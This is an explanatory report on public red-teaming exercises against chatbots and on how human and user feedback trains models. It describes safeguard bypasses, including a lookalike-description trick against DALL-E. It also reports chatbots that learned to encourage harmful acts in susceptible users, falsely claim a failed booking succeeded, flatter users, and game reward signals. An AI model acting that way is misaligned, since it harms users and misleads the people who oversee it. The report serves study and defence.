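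The comparison between models is more informative, because Anthropic assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. Models trained with RLHF became harder to provoke as they got larger, while the other kinds showed no clear trend. However, this result relies on scores from a reward model, and the RLHF models had been trained to raise those same scores. Participants' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The hardest system to attack drafted 16 answers each time and showed only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues believe it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

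### The DEF CON event

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could attack models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls the event the first public assessment of its kind. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held over 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. They worked on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to misinformation.

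That is about eight conversations per person, so most people had little time to develop an idea. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), gives the number of messages, which measures activity rather than how often the models failed. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, although they describe their analysis as independent. The organisers also sent the report to their corporate, government and civil-society partners before publishing it.

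### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a narrower exercise in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. They first held workshops to decide which stereotypes mattered most in each country. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would, without tricks. Participants flagged answers they thought were biased and gave their reasons, and trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

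Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged answers. In a later online round with 308 people, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104. The acceptance rate was about 60% both times.

In the first round, annotators accepted 67.2% of flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that models' protections are weaker outside English, though it acknowledges that participants' language skills also contributed. The gap may also come from differences between judges, since people affiliated with IMDA judged the English answers, while each country's own annotator judged those in the regional language. IMDA also found that 86.1% of successes took only one prompt, but participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for succeeding with three.

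A second challenge, in January 2026, this time tested for leaks of confidential data. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries spent three hours trying to make seven simulated applications reveal a hidden piece of text. Submitting the text counted as success, so no annotator had to judge the attempts. All participants solved at least one task in English and one in their regional language, but only six solved all seven in both.

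IMDA divided the techniques into four broad groups and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded in each group. Success rates ranged from 22% to 48% in English and from 26% to 59% in regional languages. IMDA concludes that the applications were generally more vulnerable in regional languages, though the regional rate was clearly higher for only two groups, about the same for one and lower for one. Participants faced the same seven tasks in both parts, so practice may also have raised the rate in whichever part came second. The applications were built for the contest with graded difficulty, so these percentages don't apply to commercial chatbots.

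### Three kinds of test at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined red teaming with two other kinds of test in a pilot called ARIA. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes these as model testing, which checks claimed abilities, and field testing, which examines how people normally use an application. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round for the red teaming, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025).

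NIST replaced dangerous subjects with harmless ones. In one task, an application had to avoid revealing television plots, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The other two tasks were planning meals around dietary needs and giving accurate travel advice. An application failed if it released something forbidden. It also failed if it withheld something allowed, so an evasive system like Anthropic's would not automatically do well.

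NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. The maximum is 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or doesn't do what it should:

| Type of test | Travel application | Television application | Meal application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing with fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

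Each application got its worst score in a different type of test, and that score became its overall score. This supports using all three types, because red teaming alone would have made the meal application look much better than the fixed prompts did. But there were only eight fixed prompts about meals. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, warns against using the pilot to rank models because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

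### Deciding whether the model failed

Participants want to succeed, so they are not ideal judges of their own attempts. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attacker's success. Agreement among the three raters and the attacker was low, with a kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

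Some of Singapore's annotators, by contrast, found it hard to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" and wondered whether a sliding scale would work better. A scale would record how harmful an answer was, but Anthropic's figures suggest that annotators would agree less often on the exact score. The type of kappa Ganguli and colleagues used counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, which partly explains the lower agreement figure.

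The hardest cases in Singapore were answers that could be either stereotypes or facts. For example, a chatbot that says one profession is better paid than another may be right. Some participants forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspects that the model sometimes just picked the first one mentioned. An organiser can check this by repeating the question with the groups in reverse order.

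Even in NIST's harmless tasks, annotators were sometimes unsure whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. Violations made up 29% of the clear verdicts. In a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated", they made up 18% (49 of 267). The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so the difference doesn't show that calibration made annotators more lenient.

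A language model can also judge answers, but its verdicts may influence human annotators who see them. In a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes, the organisers kept the model's verdicts off the annotators' main sheet for this reason. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes that they did so after feedback from an earlier round.

### Why successes don't give a rate of harm

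A count of successful submissions depends heavily on how many people took part, how long they tried and what earned points. To calculate a rate, an organiser also needs the number of failed attempts, which is easy to lose. IMDA writes that 55.6% of *all prompts* about race, religion or ethnicity in the English part led to a biased answer, but its table shows that this is the share of *flagged answers* that annotators accepted. Participants didn't flag answers they considered harmless, so the share of all prompts that led to a biased answer was probably lower.

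Even an accurate rate of harmful answers per attempt would not be the rate in ordinary use. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests of a certain kind, participants who make 5,000 such requests will find about 50 harmful answers. If only one ordinary conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, a million conversations will include 100 of them and produce about one harmful answer. The developer may still need to fix the fault, especially if one harmful answer could help someone hurt many people.

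Singapore's exercise was closer to ordinary use because participants avoided tricks. The results show that innocent-looking questions can produce stereotypes, and IMDA concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use". But the people asking the questions were experts looking for bias in subjects they had already identified as sensitive. ARIA's field testers came closer still to ordinary use, since they were trying to plan a meal or a trip, although NIST had chosen the tasks. Finding few harmful answers doesn't prove that a system is safe, since even thousands of conversations can easily miss a rare fault.

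### What different participants find

Lay participants can show what an ordinary person might try. In the sample that Anthropic's reviewers labelled, the most common targets were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest behaviour and bullying. Nobody in the full dataset tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. Some participants asked about weapons or drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether they could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Some other answers were less harmful than they seemed, because the model had apparently made up the "private" addresses it gave out.

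People from a community notice biases that outsiders would miss. Indian participants in Singapore's challenge asked to test for caste bias, which is not a category in the American benchmark that IMDA started from. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to be against the young. In one answer, a model gave three fictional prisoners names that matched Singaporean stereotypes about which ethnic group commits which offence. A reader unfamiliar with those stereotypes would probably see nothing wrong.

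But someone who knows a culture well may not belong to the groups that its stereotypes harm. A sociologist who studies caste, for example, might overlook something that a person from a lower caste would find insulting. There were about six specialists per country, and IMDA accepts that they may not represent the diversity within each country.

Technical specialists seem to be better at finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's staff informally discovered a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 AI researchers found 139 new ways to bypass safeguards in two days. These groups attacked different models under different rules, so the comparison is rough. A fair test would give all three groups the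 same model and the same amount of time.

### Protecting participants

Participants who get a chatbot to produce something cruel or violent have to read it. Before starting, Anthropic interviewed professionals who deal with harmful content online. It warned crowdworkers about what they might see and let them choose subjects they could tolerate, instead of assigning sensitive ones.

Reviewers have less control, because they read conversations that somebody else made as harmful as possible. Anthropic's reviewers could preview the harmful text and skip a conversation. They also shared a chat channel with the researchers, and Anthropic sent them an optional well-being survey after ten tasks. Those who responded generally reported few negative emotions, and some called the work fun. This is only moderately reassuring, because people who found the work upsetting may have stopped early or ignored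 the survey. Skipping may also leave the most disturbing conversations with the fewest reviews.

These precautions are still much better than what Rachael Sawyer described at Google's supplier GlobalLogic, where she moderated violent and sexual material without being warned first. Organisers can avoid most of the distress by using harmless substitutes for dangerous information, such as NIST's television plots or the hidden text in Singapore's second challenge. But a model that withholds a plot twist may not withhold dangerous information equally well.

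### Publicity and repairs

A public event can attract a lot of attention without making any chatbot safer. After DEF CON, the organisers announced the number of participants and messages within the month, but the companies do not appear to have published a list of what they fixed as a result. IMDA advised developers to test in more languages and planned to build benchmarks from its data, but there seems to be no public record of a developer changing a model because of the 2024 challenge.

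Companies may have fixed faults found in these exercises without announcing it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that most organisations have strong reasons not to share what red teaming finds, since the results can be embarrassing or reveal sensitive details. But if companies don't disclose what they found or fixed, outsiders can't tell a useful exercise from a publicity event.

Sometimes even the findings stay private. According to The Decoder, the exercise with the 139 new attacks was part of ARIA, and its results were still unpublished in 2025, reportedly for political reasons. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, from October 2025, discusses an in-person exercise with an undisclosed American partner, which may be the same one.

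The best evidence that these exercises can lead to fixes comes from Anthropic's exercise with crowdworkers. Anthropic used the crowdworkers' choices to make its chatbots less harmful, although the chatbots still gave some harmful answers. Anthropic controlled the models and had designed the exercise to produce training data, so it could act on the results directly. The organisers of a public event depend on each company to act on the results.

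*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to run the DEF CON event, Singapore's first challenge and ARIA's red teaming, see public red teaming as no substitute for other measures. It also notes that the DEF CON event covered only text. IMDA calls its challenge a first step. These are reasonable replies to anyone who expects one event to make chatbots safe, but they don't address the complaint that nobody can see what developers did with the findings.

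Organisers could ask developers to agree in advance to publish how many reported faults they reproduced, fixed or rejected, and then repeat the successful attempts on the next version. It also helps if participants report a general weakness rather than a single bad answer, which a developer might patch without fixing the cause. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for best single submission, explains that participants in this later challenge had to look for major flaws in a language model instead of one-off failures.

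## How feedback changes the model

A developer usually has to retrain the model to fix a general weakness rather than a single bad answer. Training requires numbers, so the developer first has to convert people's judgements into scores, which can leave out some of what the raters meant.

### From a rater's choice to a reward score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a chatbot model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, describes replacing the part of the copy that predicts the next piece of text with one that outputs a single number. Starting from a copy gives the reward model the chatbot's knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

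For each stored comparison, the reward model scores both answers. The developer then calculates a *loss*, a number that gets larger as the prediction gets worse:

loss = −ln(sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater picks the first of two answers as the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 69%. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17.

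Training changes the reward model slightly to reduce the loss. It pushes the score difference in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The unexpected choice therefore has more than twice the effect of the expected one, even if the rater clicked on the wrong answer by mistake.

When raters disagree about two responses, the average loss is lowest when the difference between the responses' scores matches how the raters split. But if the developer stores only the majority's choice, training keeps pushing the scores further apart, as if all the raters had agreed.

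Meta's raters also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in the loss, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, for example, the loss for a correct prediction in the case above would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, so training would keep widening the gap between the scores. The margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different answers. Meta later removed it because the benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

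In Meta's helpfulness test, the finished helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs where they had rated one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of the closest pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Raters also agree less with each other on close pairs, and choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm, so the overall figure of 63.2% understates the reward model's usefulness.

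### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the reinforcement step, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score as the chatbot moves away from the starting model:

reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models write this answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer with a score of 2.0 has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. Since ln 20 is about 3, the penalty is about 0.3 and the final reward is about 1.7. An answer that scores 1.8 and is as likely as it was at the start has no penalty, so its final reward is higher.

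The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the model's answers, is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. It also helps preserve variety, since the chatbot might otherwise give nearly the same high-scoring answer every time.

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with two methods. In *rejection sampling*, the chatbot generates several answers to each prompt, and the developer trains it to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the developer updates the chatbot after every small batch of scored answers and uses the updated version to generate the next batch. For the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, each PPO step took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

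### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They started from the same goal of raising the reward while limiting drift. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew which model achieves this goal best:

p_best = p_start × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. It is far too expensive to calculate, because there are so many possible answers. But the formula also works in reverse and gives the reward that a particular model would be best for:

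r = β × ln(p_best / p_start) + β × ln Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining difference into the ordinary reward-model loss:

loss = −ln(sigmoid(β × ln(p_new / p_start for the chosen answer) − β × ln(p_new / p_start for the rejected answer)))

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63. The developer only has to calculate how likely each model is to write the two stored answers, which saves a lot of computing because the chatbot doesn't have to write new ones during training.

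In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), direct preference optimisation, or DPO, matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single questions. Its main weakness, which follows from its simplicity, is that in its basic form it learns only from answers already in the dataset. With PPO, the reward model can score new answers that the chatbot starts giving during training.

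### Why old comparisons lose value

The first comparisons for a new chatbot may mostly show that people prefer relevant answers to rambling ones. Once all its answers are relevant, the developer needs to know which of two relevant answers has the better explanation. The old data contains little information about that, so a reward model trained only on it can't reliably score these answers.

*Llama 2* describes how Meta used human feedback to improve its chatbot. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the chatbot. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models and five successive versions of the chatbot, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round of training, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers. It also included comparisons between the new and previous versions in the next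 batch, so it could check for improvement without a separate test.

Older training data can still be useful. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its reward model's training data because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta at first trained each version of the chatbot on only the best answers from the previous version. When one version, RLHF-V3, became worse at writing rhyming poems, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures.

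### Giving inconsistent judgements less weight

Once the developer has recorded a winner, ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for both how reliable the raters are and how much they agree.

The method first estimates which answer in each pair is really better, or whether the two are tied. It uses these estimates to work out how often each rater is right, then gives the more reliable raters more influence and estimates again. It repeats these steps until the results settle, then removes the likely ties. The method raised the share of pairs counted as ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2 with its disputed items restored. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had examined both datasets for causes of disagreement.

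The remaining pairs get a weight based on agreement. Let P be the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, leaving out ties. The agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. One version of the method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by (tanh(s) + 1) / 2, where tanh is a function that levels off as s grows. If five raters are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of about 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The close vote still counts for more than half as much as the unanimous one.

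Huang and colleagues tried the method with two chatbot models, two datasets and three ways of training on comparisons. Of 36 scores, 32 rose and four fell, and the researchers mark 15 of the rises as statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, a variant of DPO that had become unstable on some of the data. In one case, the win rate of a model trained with SimPO rose from 6.1% to 26.1% on a set of hard prompts, but the model had scored 36.9% before any of this training. The gains with ordinary DPO were modest, such as a rise from 43.7% to 46.6% on the same prompts for the Llama model trained on MultiPref.

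Most of that gain came from the cleaner labels, since leaving out the agreement weights still gave 45.4%. Dropping the comparisons that raters felt least confident about gave 45.2%, so a developer could get some of the benefit with much less work. Language models judged all these results, and the largest chatbot had 8 billion parameters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each judgement's position in the list instead.

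A more basic objection is that the method assumes each pair has one true preference, so it would also reduce the influence of raters with consistent but unusual values.

### Ratings, rubrics and written critiques

A developer can train the reward model to predict a rater's score directly, penalising the squared error. If a rater gave an answer 6 out of 7 and the model predicted 4, the loss is 2², or 4. The developer can also turn two ratings of answers to the same prompt into a comparison, as Huang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. Comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters if the same person gave both ratings, but they don't record whether both answers were bad.

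With a rubric, each criterion gets a score, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Developers can choose the weights by hand or fit them to people's choices with the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. Fitted weights show what the raters favored, which isn't always what the developer wants the chatbot to learn. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied whether people like answers that draw on their past chats, and the two largest weights were for the number of headings and the length of the answer. A chatbot trained on that reward could raise its score by adding unnecessary headings.

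A written critique is harder to turn into a number, so developers usually have someone improve the answer and then train the model on the result. For Llama 3, Meta's raters sometimes edited the answer they had chosen, which gave a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which the model learns to write the kind of answer that would receive a given piece of feedback, such as "correct but too long". The developer then asks it for answers that would receive praise, collects new feedback on them and repeats the process. This lets the model learn from the content of a critique, but only if it can already understand the critique.

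### Checking AI graders against people

Developers also use language models as graders, because models can judge far more answers than human raters can. To check a grader, a developer sets aside comparisons that people have already judged, hides their choices from the grader, and counts how often it picks the same answer. The developer should show the grader each pair in both orders, and compare its rate of agreement with that of a very simple rule.

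In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people's strong preferences 58.1% of the time, and giving it a list of criteria added only 1.5 points. Always choosing the answer that ignored the user's past chats would have matched those preferences 55.0% of the time. The standard error with 291 pairs of answers is almost 3 points, so GPT-5.2 was not clearly better than that rule with or without the criteria.

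GPT-5.2 judged each pair in both orders and chose the personalised answer in 67.2% of pairs, while people chose it in 45.0%. A chatbot trained on GPT-5.2's judgments would therefore probably bring up users' personal details more often than users want.

The grader whose weights the team had fitted to people's choices did much better. On the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time. A developer could let such a grader handle the clear cases and send the rest to raters. However, the team had not yet used this grader to train a chatbot, and a grader that predicts choices between existing answers well may do worse once a chatbot is trained to score well with it.

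Meta's earlier results also suggest caution about using a model as the grader. With GPT-4 grading, the final Llama 2-Chat beat an early version of ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. With people grading, the two were almost even, and Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The two tests used different prompts, so the change of grader may explain only part of the gap.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

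A reward model scores some answers too highly, and training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, including these. Beyond some point in training, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model as the judge and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers split into a training set for smaller reward models and a test set. They then optimised a chatbot model for a smaller model's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

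They did this both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which means writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. Take a = 1 and b = 0.25 as an example. The gold score peaks at d = 2, where it has risen by 1, and by d = 4 the whole gain is gone. A drift of 2 corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. With reinforcement learning the curve had a slightly different formula but also rose and then fell.

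Random errors alone would not necessarily produce a fall in quality. If a score were the true quality plus an independent error, and both were normally distributed with equal spread, half of every gain in the score would still be real, so quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have had a different pattern. For example, a reward model that always overrates confident answers can lead training further and further in the wrong direction.

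Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as simply stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear formula for its effect, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

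The gold judge was a model, so these experiments don't show where the peak lies for human judges. DPO leaves out the reward model but is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO-type methods when GPT-4 judged the answers, and correcting for length did not prevent it. Meta reported no such decline for Llama 2-Chat and suspected that its fresh comparisons helped. Developers can check for over-optimisation by having people compare several versions saved during training, since the last version may not be the best.

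### Training on users' reactions

Users' thumbs and emoji reactions are free and plentiful, but they usually apply to a single answer, so the developer has no pair of answers to compare. The developer can instead train a model to predict the probability p of a positive reaction. The loss is −ln p if the user reacted positively and −ln(1 − p) if not.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a predictor of which Meta AI chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji from users. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The team counted all other messages as negative, although most users who don't leave a heart probably just don't bother to. The predictor gave low scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing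 true answers from false ones.

Meta then trained a chatbot on three rewards, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. It tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
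| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who sent an unclear message. This is over-optimisation in a real product, because the chatbot had learned to produce a sign of a satisfying conversation when no such conversation had taken place.

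The paper's introduction presents the 28% gain as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved it lost 16% on the helpfulness score. In absolute terms, the gain was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The milder version's gain has a 95% range of under 1% to almost 19%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

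Hearts were better for predicting users' reactions than for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Developers cannot assume that such a score stays as accurate once they train on it.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Some users give a thumbs up to answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such users. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

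In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to encourage them, despite its earlier safety training. In a more realistic test, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged these users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when the descriptions did not call users gullible.

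Standard tests can easily miss such behaviour. Those for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In a second setting, where a chatbot had to book travel but its booking tool failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that the booking had worked, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

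Williams and colleagues simulated these users, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Their results show that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to single out particular users, but they do not show that any public chatbot has learned to do so. Paid raters are a safer source of feedback in this respect because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

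Later evidence supports the general concern. In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's approval may be a poor guide to their interests. This doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a public product.

Feedback can also mislead without anyone being susceptible. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. On customer-service tasks, the users could not see whether the model had done what they asked. A separate program read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the model for.

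On shopping tasks, where users did know the outcome, an early version of the program mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of five models collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models then did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes, but they later got worse because so few clear verdicts were left to learn from. Developers that use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should therefore check a sample of the approved answers against what happened, such as whether the refund went through.

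### Fixes that need no retraining

The quickest fix is usually to change the *system instructions*, text the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI did this as a stopgap in April 2025 before it withdrew the sycophantic update. A new instruction takes effect at once and is easy to undo, but it applies to every conversation, so "Do not flatter the user" might also make the chatbot colder towards someone who is grieving.

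The model also has to keep following an instruction as the conversation continues. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat stopped doing so after a few turns, so Meta trained the model on conversations that kept to an instruction throughout. It then followed instructions consistently for more than 20 turns.

Developers can also revise the written rules for the chatbot's behaviour. A new rule changes the model only through the system instructions, an AI grader or new training data, but it also gives raters and engineers the same definition of a fault. Without a shared definition, a rater may keep rewarding behaviour that an engineer is trying to remove.

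A filter is a separate program that checks a user's message or the chatbot's answer and can block it or trigger another draft. The weakness of filters is false alarms. In a test, Meta's safety reward model, at the threshold used in training, caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test had the same mix, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. In ordinary use, perhaps 1% of answers are unsafe. A filter with the same error rates would then flag about 580 of every 10,000 answers, and roughly nine in ten of those would be safe.

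A tester's report can also become a permanent test case. Staff find the shortest conversation that still produces the fault, remove personal details and write down what counts as a failure. They then run the test many times, because a fault that appears only sometimes can be absent from a few runs by chance. If a fault still appeared in 20% of runs, thirty runs would all be clean only about once in 800 attempts.

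It makes sense to add reworded versions of each test prompt, and a few similar prompts where the supposed fault is the right behaviour. Without the similar prompts, a chatbot that had stopped giving any medical advice would pass a test for dangerous medical advice. Developers should keep some of these prompts out of the training data, or the model may learn to pass the test without losing the fault. Running the whole collection on each new version catches old faults that return. A permanent test of rhyming would have exposed the decline in RLHF-V3 straight away.

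### Tracing a change back to a report

There is little public evidence that a particular report led to a particular change. The clearest case is Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations, which it introduced soon after testers posted disturbing chats. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after its public survey, but it based the changes on patterns in many responses, not on single reports. Meta explained clearly how one fault led it to make one change in training after RLHF-V3, though it found the fault through its own analysis.

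The effect of particular feedback is hard to trace, partly because of secrecy. A single comparison among 1.4 million also has almost no visible effect on the trained model, and a new version usually differs from the old one in many other ways. To show that a group of reports caused an improvement, a developer would have to train the model both with and without them, which is too expensive to do routinely. The effect of a changed instruction or filter is much easier to trace, because the developer can switch off the change and run the same test case again.

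## How testers' findings enter the decision to release

Before a developer changes the training data, the instructions or a filter, somebody has to decide that a reported fault is real and serious enough to act on. If the model is unreleased, this happens in *release review*, when the developer weighs the test evidence and decides whether and how to launch.

### From a report to a decision

Staff first try to reproduce the fault on the version the tester used, and then on the current release candidate, where it may no longer occur. They run the same conversation many times to estimate the failure rate. If 6 of 200 runs fail, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. Reviewers also need to estimate how many users will start such a conversation, which they can't do from a tester's report.

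*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI handles findings from outside experts who attack its models. These red teamers usually record the conversation, the subject, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and how they chose that level. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model's answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. A finding can easily go unresolved at this step, because no team may be responsible for a fault that breaks no rule.

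In 2024, red teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering. This could help with fraud, and it was also an error, because the assistant should keep to its preset voice. OpenAI used the red teamers' recordings to develop protections and a test that detects when the model departs from that voice. Red teamers testing the image generator DALL-E got past its block on sexual images by describing things that only look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

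The version that testers see affects what a developer can do with their findings. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do and leaves time for changes, but later training may make the findings obsolete. A nearly finished version is closer to what users will get, but leaves little time to fix anything. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

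If a fix isn't ready, the developer can delay the launch or restrict access. OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high-risk.

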